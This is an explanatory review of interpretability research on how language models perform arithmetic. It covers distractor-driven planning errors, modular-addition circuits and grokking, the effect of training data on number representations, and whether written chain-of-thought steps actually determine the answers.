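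The researchers then took 346 pairs in which the model solved the problem with a harmless clause but failed with the distractor. In the failed run, they replaced the vectors at the question's tokens with those from the successful run. This fully restored the probability of the right answer up to layer 22, but the effect had fallen to 0.10 by layer 36. The distractor therefore causes most of the error between layers 22 and 36, before most of the numbers reach the answer position at layer 40.

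That timing suggests that the error lies in the choice of operations. The kiwi answers show the same kind of error, because the sum 44 + 58 + 83 = 185 is correct and the only mistake is subtracting five from it. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that poor results on altered problems, including those of Mirzadeh and colleagues, could stem from arithmetic mistakes. Such mistakes don't seem to be the main reason distractors lead to wrong answers.

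The results also don't fully support the view that the models only match patterns. Llama-3.3-70B can go through an orderly series of stages and still include an irrelevant quantity in its plan. A planning stage could rely on patterns such as "smaller, so subtract", and finding where the model makes a decision doesn't show what the decision is based on.

### The heads behind the wrong plan

To find the attention heads involved, Qu and Gomes looked at solutions in which the model had used the distractor. In each one, they found the first sentence that mentions the distractor's number and took its opening token as the moment when the solution goes wrong. They then scored every head by its effect on that token:

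score = Σ α(p) × v(p)

The sum runs over the tokens p of the distractor clause. α(p) is the head's attention weight on token p, and v(p) is how much the information the head copies from p raises or lowers the logit of the opening token. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads raised this logit and 134 lowered it.

The researchers switched these heads off on ordinary problems that the model normally solves. Separately, they doubled the heads' output on distractor problems that the model normally gets wrong. The table shows the share of right answers after each change:

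| Heads | Ordinary problems, heads off | Distractor problems, output doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 134 that work against the distractor | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 163 that favour the distractor | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| All 297 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Random heads from other layers | 0.98 | 0.19 |

Without the 297 heads, the model failed almost all the problems it had solved before. Doubling the heads that counteract the distractor corrected about half of the failures, compared with a fifth for random heads.

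A drop to 0.02 could mean that the model misread the problems or could no longer calculate, so Qu and Gomes also examined the errors. They sampled 60 failed solutions for each set of heads they turned off. Two people labelled each solution without knowing which heads were off. A failure counted as a planning error only if both agreed that the model had understood the problem but had chosen wrong operations or left some out. Planning errors made up 0.91 of the failures with the 297 heads off and 0.10 of those with random heads off.

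In one problem, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city that is 42 miles across, so it needs 398 ÷ 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With random heads turned off, the model chose the right operations but answered 5,570. With the 297 heads turned off, it worked out the time per mile but never multiplied it by 42, and answered 398.

### How well the explanation holds up

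The random heads came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the comparison shows only that the chosen heads matter more than heads elsewhere in the network. Switching off 297 other heads from the same layers as the chosen ones might also have ruined the plan. The chosen set is also large compared with the six heads that Nikankin and colleagues needed for most plain sums in Llama3-8B, though choosing among several operations may require more.

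The labels in the table also don't reliably describe what the heads do. If 163 heads really drew the model towards the distractor, doubling their output should have made the model less accurate, but it corrected a third of the failures. Qu and Gomes point out that the score measures only a head's direct effect on one token through its attention to one clause, whereas doubling its output changes all its effects throughout the solution. Since the model can hardly solve ordinary problems without these heads, they probably help with planning in general and pick up the distractor along with other information.

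The researchers repeated the work on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and Qwen-2.5-14B, which has 48. The stages occurred in the same order in both. In Gemma, planning ended at layer 27 and binding at layer 32. In Qwen, planning ended at layer 31 and binding at layer 37, which agrees well with what Cheng and colleagues found for the same model using different problems. In both models, most of the harm from distractors also occurred before planning ended.

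The experiments on heads were less consistent:

| | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary problems, heads off** | | |
| Against the distractor | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Favouring the distractor | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Random | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| **Distractor problems, output doubled** | | |
| Against the distractor | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Favouring the distractor | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.22 | 0.21 |

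Switching off either set of heads greatly harmed performance in both Qwen and Gemma, though the set whose removal did more harm differed between them. In Qwen, doubling the heads' output helped little more than doubling that of random heads, and the differences of 0.03 and 0.05 are smaller than the margins of error. In Gemma, doubling the output of the heads that favour the distractor helped more than doubling that of the heads that work against it. All three models therefore seem to choose operations in a similar part of the network, but only Llama shows much evidence of heads that can correct a solution when a distractor has led it astray.

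### Symbols, stories and code

Once a model has the operation and the numbers, it may use some of the same neurons as for a plain sum, rather than a separate set for stories. Naganna and colleagues found neurons that Llama-3-8B uses whether a problem is written in symbols, as a short story or in Python code. Two smaller Llama 3 models also have such neurons.

The researchers ranked the neurons in each late layer of Llama-3-8B by importance, separately for each format. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when they were longer. This suggests that the formats share a core of important neurons, while the less important ones tend to be specific to one format. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and setting the others to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right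 answer, but multiplication and division needed more neurons.

The shared neurons don't always respond to the same things in each format. Naganna and colleagues sorted them by type of rule, such as a range or a remainder. For addition, 54 percent of the neurons matched exactly the same types in all three formats, but for the other operations only 20 to 25 percent did. Partial agreement was much more common, and the average overlap between two formats was about 75 percent.

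Although the formats share neurons, Llama-3-8B got 97 percent of multiplications right in code, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in stories. The cause of this gap may lie earlier in the network. The study left the attention heads and all layers before layer 16 intact, so the shared neurons received an operation and operands that the rest of the model had already identified. The findings therefore concern the final calculation, not how the model extracts the operation and operands from the story.

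### Language circuits and arithmetic circuits

A model might understand the story in a word problem using the same components that handle grammar and word meaning. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The tasks included sums, word problems, writing out an expression in words without calculating it, and choosing a verb form, as in "The keys on the cabinet are".

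For each task, they kept the most important 2.5 percent of the model's connections as the circuit. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks, giving all connections outside the circuit their values from a second prompt with a different answer. As before, a score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and scores can fall below 0 or above 1. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

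| Circuit found on | Sums | Word problems | Writing out expressions | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Writing out expressions | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb forms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit for word problems handles sums as well as the circuit for sums does. It also does well at writing out expressions but is useless for choosing verb forms. Sums written in words use much the same circuit as sums written in digits, so this difference between tasks doesn't just reflect whether a prompt contains words or numerals.

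Kisako and colleagues also compared two tasks that require grouping. One is to find which part of 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first, and the other is to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence such as "many students study". The circuit for each task did not work well on the other. The researchers conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits.

This conclusion is reasonable for most of the tasks. For word problems, however, the second prompt was the same story with a number changed. The model interprets both versions in much the same way, so this interpretation still works even when the connections involved are not part of the circuit. The method therefore mostly finds the connections that carry the changed number and its consequences, and it can't show whether understanding the story depends on the language circuits.

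The models also answered only 11 to 37 percent of these word problems correctly, because they had to answer without writing any steps. A better test would use easier stories with the same numbers but different operations, such as Cheng and colleagues' stories in which someone finds seashells or loses them to the tide.

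## How training produces these circuits

Researchers often say that a model's arithmetic circuits are learned rather than programmed, meaning that the procedure came from adjusting the model's weights to predict examples. The claim would be wrong if the procedure were in the program code or in a rule that the designers supplied during training, and doubtful if the same circuit appeared whatever data the network saw. Researchers can check both possibilities by examining networks at different points in training and by changing the data.

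### A small network that stops memorising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 112 + 1 gives 0. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network trained repeatedly on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers kept the rest for testing.

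The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The finished network places numbers on circles and adds their angles, much as described earlier for larger models. It relies on five circles, which the numbers from 0 to 112 go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. Each possible answer c then gets a score that is roughly the sum of five waves:

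score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For the right answer, every cosine is 1, so the total is 5 if all five waves are equally strong. The wave with k = 14 hardly distinguishes the right answer from the number that is 8 higher, whose cosine is 0.998. But the total for that number across all five waves is only about 1.4.

Removing any of these five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them better. This is strong evidence that the network uses the waves, even though its designers had put no sines or cosines into it.

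To find out when the method appeared, Nanda and colleagues went back to versions of the network saved during training. They tested each one with only the five frequencies left in its output, and again with only those five removed. Training had three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
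| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | It relied on them more and more, although its test results stayed poor |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The memorised answers faded, and the test results suddenly improved |

The general method therefore took shape well before the test scores improved. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all weights towards zero. The circles solve the task with smaller weights than a memorised list does, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised. With enough training pairs, training and test results improved together.

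### Why the weights turn into waves

A network could in principle add modulo 113 without using waves, so the fact that it learns to use them still needs an explanation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives one from the training data. When the first number is 3, the answer is the second number shifted by 3, and every other first number produces a shift of a different size. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under all of these shifts and change only their phase (where their peaks fall).

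In a simple two-layer network with small starting weights, this means that each frequency r grows almost independently of the others:

rate of change of u_r ≈ C · w_r · v̄_r − λ · u_r

Here u_r, v_r and w_r are complex numbers that give the strength and phase of that frequency in a neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. The bar means the complex conjugate, C is a constant, and λ is the amount of weight decay. Because growth depends on a product of strengths, a frequency that starts stronger grows faster, while weight decay shrinks those that grow too slowly.

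He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove a similar result. The frequency that wins the competition within each neuron is the one that starts out strongest and whose phases are closest to lining up. In their experiment with addition modulo 23, each of 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. The weights therefore form waves because of the task, but which wave each neuron gets depends on the random starting weights.

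Wang and colleagues also gave 10 percent of their training sums random answers, and found that whether the network learned to add depended on weight decay, a setting that contains no information about addition. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training answers, including the random ones, but got none of the test sums right. With a little (λ = 0.0001), it still learned the random answers but also solved almost all the test sums. At 0.0005 it learned the general rule but not the random answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

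### One task, more than one method

Networks trained on the same sums may learn different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some appeared to use the Clock, which adds the two numbers' angles on a circle. Others used a method the researchers named the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle.

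A clock face shows how this works. The pairs 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8, and both have their midpoint on the line from the centre to 4. The pair 9 + 11 makes 20, which is also 8 on a clock, and its midpoint is on the same line extended past the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre.

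The two methods therefore predict different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to 0 as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. In a network whose attention heads gave every position the same weight, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in scores for each circle, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. With one circle left, this network got 33 percent of sums right, but with three it got 91 percent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

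Zhong and colleagues varied how far attention could depart from equal weights. Networks tended to learn the Clock when attention was freer and the Pizza when it was more restricted, and wider networks needed freer attention to switch from the Pizza to the Clock. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met the researchers' strict standard for circular number vectors. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and how those networks add is mostly unknown.

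Two later studies dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks and examined all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. The networks thought to use the Clock showed the same disc of midpoints as the Pizza networks, and so did the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

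In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe a method the networks share, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. The number of frequencies in their networks grew only logarithmically with the modulus.

The evidence for a shared disc is strong because it covers many more networks than the original study and includes one of that study's own examples. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the products that the Clock requires in GPT-J, and this evidence suggests another way that the model might add. Nobody specified how the networks should add, whether researchers count one method or two.

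Training can also produce less obvious procedures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime number turned multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that stores the exponents 2 and 3 only has to add them. Earlier researchers found no clear pattern in such networks because they looked for waves in the numbers themselves rather than in the exponents.

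### Heuristic neurons during Pythia's training

A general language model is rarely trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums, so it may not learn arithmetic in such distinct phases. Nikankin and colleagues could test this in Pythia-6.9B because its developers had published versions saved throughout training. They started with the version from step 23,000, the earliest that did well at arithmetic, and examined one every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

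Some of the finished model's heuristic neurons already followed their final rules at training step 23,000, and the number that did so rose gradually over later steps.

The earlier versions also had heuristic neurons that later lost their role, and these could have belonged to a different method that the model abandoned. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues measured how well each version's circuit worked with all its heuristic neurons and with only those that kept their role to the end. The neurons that kept their role accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution in each version. The others contributed less and gradually lost their role.

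Finally, they looked for a competing mechanism. Switching off the neurons that best matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero, even in the earlier versions. A competing mechanism that didn't depend on these neurons should have kept some answers right.

Pythia-6.9B seems to have extended and refined one mechanism from step 23,000 onwards. The experiment can't show how that mechanism began, because the model could already do some arithmetic at the first checkpoint tested. It may have relied on memorisation before then. Pythia-6.9B is also weak at arithmetic, and a better model might develop differently.

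### What ordinary text teaches about numbers

The circles in general language models must come mainly from text that isn't about arithmetic. To investigate this, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They removed one property of the data at a time and checked what happened to the number vectors.

A Fourier spike, a strong signal at some period, is different from usable remainder classes, which let a linear probe sort numbers by their remainder.

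Usable classes require a spike but, as mentioned earlier, a spike doesn't guarantee them. Fu and colleagues show why with an imaginary network that stores each number n as a single value:

e(n) = A × (n mod 10) + B × ⌊n / 10⌋

The first term depends on the last digit and the second on the rest of the number. With A = 5, two choices of B give:

| Number | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 35.03 | 66 |
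| 18 | 40.03 | 71 |
| 27 | 35.06 | 97 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 |

When B is 0.03, all the numbers up to 999 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and no others do. A probe can separate the ten last-digit groups perfectly. When B is 31, the groups are mixed along the whole line, and no linear probe can get more than 10.9 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. But neighbouring groups' averages are 5 apart in both cases, so the spike at period 10 is equally strong.

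To measure how usable the classes are, the researchers adjusted the probe's accuracy for guessing:

score = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

T is the number of possible remainders. For remainders after division by 10, a score of 85.4 means that the probe was right about 87 percent of the time. The table shows how this score changed when the researchers altered the numbers in the text or limited what the model could see at once:

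| Training condition | Remainder-10 score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 64 tokens visible together | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Only 2 tokens visible together | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random | Chance |

Swapping the numbers kept realistic sequences, such as 1998 followed by 1999, but moved them into unrelated texts. The model lost most of its score, so the words around a number must carry much of the information about its remainder. When the model saw only one number at a time, it could learn from the surrounding words but not from other numbers, and it scored 45.0. With either source of information alone, the model scored far below its original result.

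The random replacement kept only how often each number occurred. The spikes were still there, but the probe did no better than guessing. This is the clearest evidence that the usable classes come from the data, because the architecture, tokenizer and training procedure didn't change. The experiments don't show which words or phrases matter most.

Usable classes also seem to help models learn arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. But replacing the numbers at random also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text, so the remainders may not be the only reason.

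The spikes and the probe scores both rose smoothly during training on text, without the sudden jump of grokking. The change in Pythia-6.9B was also gradual. Other remainders were harder to learn. Probe scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance in the 300-million-weight models, but reached 84 for 7 and 92 for 9 in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

### Why the LSTM failed

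Whether a model developed usable classes also depended on its architecture. When trained on the original text, the transformer and two newer kinds of recurrent network, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, all developed them. The LSTM had strong spikes but no usable classes, even when it was reduced from 12 layers to 4.

The original LSTM's classes overlapped, as in the imaginary network with B = 31. When the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input as a transformer layer does, the score rose to 85 for telling odd from even and to 39 for remainders after division by 10. So the original LSTM failed at least partly because of how its layers were connected.

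The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also affected the scores. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW than with Muon.

### Training on addition alone

Models can also learn these remainders without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights on only sums. The models developed clear spikes and nearly perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10 when the numbers had up to nine digits, regardless of the optimizer. When all operands and results were below 1,000, the vectors differed from run to run and the probe scores stayed near chance.

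The difference comes from the tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits. To add 700 and 600 inside a longer sum, the model has to write 300 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000:

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000

Since 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, learning remainders for these divisors helps with every three-digit group. A sum below 1,000 fits in one token and never wraps around to 0, so nothing in the task favours learning these remainders. Experiments with six-digit sums confirmed this. The model learned the usual remainders when each token held three digits, but not when the tokenizer made most of the numbers single tokens.

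This may also explain a result from Zhou and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 XL on addition from random weights, using numbers small enough to be single tokens. The model developed no Fourier features in its number vectors or its intermediate predictions.

Changing the number base changed the periods too. With six-digit sums in base 10, the probes were perfect for 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they were perfect for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the factors of each base. Addition modulo 10 can be split into separate additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5. But 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so it can't be split into smaller factors that have no common factor. The explanation fits all three bases, but three cases are too few to establish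 a general rule.

### How much the designers decide

One could object that the designers may have programmed the arithmetic indirectly, since the tokenizer sets the periods, the attention design affects the method and weight decay determines whether a network generalises.

The designers' choices limit what training can find, but none of them contains a procedure for adding. A tokenizer that splits 1234567 into groups of digits doesn't specify what to do with those groups. Weight decay shrinks every weight in the same way, whether the network is learning sums or grammar. Fu and colleagues kept all these choices fixed and still made the remainder classes disappear by randomising the numbers in the training text.

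Designers sometimes give more direct help. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, added a vector to each digit that encodes its position within its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best models reached 99 percent accuracy on sums of 100-digit numbers. The vectors help the network line up the digits, but it still has to learn how to add them and when to carry. Bai and colleagues went further by training a network to produce the running sums of long multiplication. They supplied part of the procedure, so it would be misleading to call the result entirely learned.

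*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) presents a harder case for the claim. Zhong and Andreas gave two-layer transformers random weights and froze all the attention heads and MLPs, so training could change only the input vectors for tokens and positions and the final matrix that produces the output. The networks still got 100 percent of test problems right, both in addition modulo 199 and in ordinary addition of ten-digit numbers with the digits in reverse order. Their number vectors also formed circles.

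The frozen layers must therefore have been able to do the necessary computation before training started. Zhong and Andreas conclude that randomly initialized transformers already have some algorithmic abilities, and that training only has to find inputs and outputs that use them.

In Zhong and Andreas's experiments, the frozen weights were random numbers, so nobody had programmed the circuit into them. The network needed many of these weights. Networks with frozen weights solved every modular addition problem in the test when their vectors had 1,024 entries, but only 1.3 percent when the vectors had 16. Networks of that smaller size solved 97.2 percent when training could change all their weights. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output matrix of the large network, it got 0.4 percent of the test sums right, about what guessing would achieve.

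## Whether the written steps do the work

Most of the circuits described so far produce an answer in one forward pass. When a model writes out its reasoning first, it might use each written result to calculate the next one. Or it might arrive at the answer before it writes much, and then produce steps that lead up to it.

When a model writes out a calculation, each written result becomes a new input, so a calculation with five steps can use many forward passes instead of one. To test whether models work this way, researchers check when each value becomes available and what happens when they change the written steps.

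### Dating each value in a chain of equations

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (chain of thought), gave models short chains of equations. In "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", the model has to find B before it can find A. They also gave the models three solved examples showing how to write the solution: copy the equations, write B = 5, substitute to get A = 1 + 5, and write A = 6. The problems had five levels of complexity, and every value was a single digit.

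The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable. They dated a variable v to the first position where a probe in any layer was right more than 90 percent of the time on new problems:

t\*(v) = smallest t for which max over layers l of accuracy(t, l, v) > 0.9

Position 0 is where the model starts writing, so a negative t\* means that the value was readable before then. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

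| Problem | Value | Best probe accuracy before writing | First reliably readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 100% | In the question |
| | A | 35.8% | At the step "A = 3" |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 50.5% | At the step "B = 5" |
| | A | 17.9% | At the step "A = 6" |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | C | 43.7% | Never |

The model has B = 2 from the start because the question states it. Probes could reliably read the values it had to calculate for the answer only while it was writing. C is not needed for the answer, and no probe could read it reliably at any point. The other eight models showed the same pattern on the two-step problem in the middle of the table.

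The probe's 50.5 percent accuracy for B suggests that the model had partly worked it out while processing the question, since guessing among ten digits would be right about 10 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker for A. The probe had the same accuracy, 17.8 percent, on five of the nine models, probably because it could do no better than name the most common digit.

Probes can also mislead about timing, because a value may become readable only when the model is about to write it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.5-4B with logic puzzles that have several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97 percent of the time, but another identified the final answer only 22 percent of the time, close to chance. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, however, the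 final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues also warn that a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. The probes of the equations therefore show when values become easy to read, but not whether the model had them earlier in another form.

### What the final answer depends on

Kudo and colleagues also ran patching experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B. For example, A is 6 in "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3" and 7 in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4". As the model processed the first problem and its written solution, they replaced the vectors at one equation with those from the second problem, four layers at a time, and checked whether the final answer changed from 6 to 7.

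Patching the written solution often changed the answer, while patching the question had little effect. The influence came mostly from the most recent text that contained the information the model needed. In the first example, patching "B = 2 + 3" in the solution changed the 5 in the next step, "B = 5", but patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect on it. When the model later wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", only the step "B = 5" strongly influenced it, so the model apparently read the result from that step instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

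On this evidence, the researchers call the written chains "faithful reflections of the model's internal computation". This sense of "faithful" is unrelated to circuit faithfulness, the score used in earlier sections. The evidence supports their conclusion well for the link from the steps to the answer. But the researchers kept the written text fixed while patching, and that text already contained copies of every number the model needed. They also deliberately did not examine whether the model's state before writing determines what it writes.

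When the examples went straight to the answer, Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8 percent of the two-step problems right, so it can often do both steps without writing the first one. With only "B = 5" written before the answer, it got 99.5 percent right. Before any output, a probe could read A with 40.8 percent accuracy when the examples showed no steps, but only 17.9 percent when they showed full solutions. This suggests that the model does less of the calculation in advance when it is going to write the steps.

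### Early answers and the text that follows

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They studied Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion weights and GPT-OSS-20B, all trained to reason at length before answering. After each sentence of the reasoning, they ended it artificially and made the model answer at once. This gave a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last change is at

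t\* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

Across their tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32 percent of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine four very different tasks:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changes | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 35.7% |
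| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| Maths questions with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 42.6% |

(The percentages in the table count every change. The 32 percent ignores brief ones that the model soon reversed.)

The model almost always chose the same tool with or without reasoning, but it changed its answer at least once on about four in five maths questions. GPT-OSS-20B, at its medium reasoning setting, kept the same answer throughout on only 8 percent of the maths questions. Removing essentially all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 60 percentage points on maths questions and 15 points on multiple-choice questions. The paper's title therefore overstates the case when applied to arithmetic and other mathematics. The model usually needs some of the written reasoning to reach its answer, but often keeps writing after it has one.

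That later text may still be useful. If a model checks its work and finds no mistake, the answer stays the same, but finding one might have changed it. Researchers can identify the last change to the answer only after the model has finished. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict when Qwen3-4B could safely stop. On maths questions, using the probe reduced reasoning tokens by 41 percent and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. So a good part of the later text is unnecessary on average, though it isn't always clear in advance which part.

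### Cutting off and corrupting the steps

Both tests are based on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which studied an assistant model with 175 billion weights. Lanham and colleagues illustrate their method with 5!, which is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. They can cut the reasoning off before the model writes 120, or change the 120 to 100 and let the model continue. If the final answer becomes 100, the written result affected the answer.

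They measured roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where they made the change. For AQuA, which contains algebra word problems, the average was 0.44 when they cut the reasoning short and 0.52 when they inserted a mistake. For ARC Easy, which contains simple school science questions, the averages were 0.02 and 0.07, respectively. The model got 96 percent of the ARC Easy questions right with or without reasoning, but reasoning raised its score on AQuA from 28 to 43 percent.

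Lanham and colleagues then varied difficulty directly, using sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning more often when the sums were easier and the models were larger. The researchers also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths, which gave the model extra tokens to process but no written results. The dots didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight multiple-choice tasks, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

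A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, written reasoning raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 percent, yet among the tasks tested, only AQuA's answers depended more on the reasoning.

Each test has a weakness. Cutting off the text removes information, as *CRoS* (2026) points out, so a changed answer may reflect that loss rather than the reasoning's normal role. Inserting an error can make a model copy a wrong number it would otherwise never have used. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models often copied a plausible but wrong final value. Cutting off the end of the reasoning generally did less harm than inserting such an error, especially in models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

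### One wrong number in an easy problem or a hard one

The most direct recent test of whether models rely more on their written steps when problems are harder is *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). Jia and Mu took solutions that a model had gotten right, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. When the change was to a number or operator, Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time on GSM8K and 64.5 percent of the time on difficult multistep arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 12 percent and about 78 percent.

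Adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it, so larger or more noticeable errors don't explain the gap between the two tasks. The 64.5 percent figure is an extreme case, however. With changed numbers in two other tasks from the same collection, counting objects and evaluating true-or-false expressions, Gemma-2-9B gave wrong answers only 16 to 19 percent of the time.

Jia and Mu's conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks goes further than the experiment supports for GSM8K. Even Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, failed most of Qu and Gomes's GSM8K-based problems when it had to answer without written steps, so Gemma-2-9B probably can't solve most such problems that way either. But after a changed step, it can go back to the question, work out the right number and write new steps from there. The result shows that the model doesn't need one particular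 step to be correct, but it doesn't show that the model can do without written steps.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a reasoning model, was harder to mislead. Its error rate was 5.1 percent on GSM8K and 16.8 percent on the hardest of the three task sets, compared with 40.9 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Such models may be better at catching mistakes in their own text, but the comparison is rough because the researchers used only the DeepSeek model's longer solutions.

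### Steps that seem to make no difference

Other researchers have looked for the steps that matter within long solutions. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in a step and had the model answer immediately afterwards. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

score = ½ ( |P₁ − P₀| with earlier steps intact + |P₁ − P₀| with earlier steps changed )

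P₁ is the probability of the model's original answer when the step is intact, and P₀ is that answer's probability when the step is changed. If changing the step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 in the first case and from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second, the score is the average drop, (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3.

When Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion weights, worked on competition-style problems from the MATH collection, about 35 percent of its written steps scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions and asked the model for the answer again, its accuracy stayed almost the same. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead.

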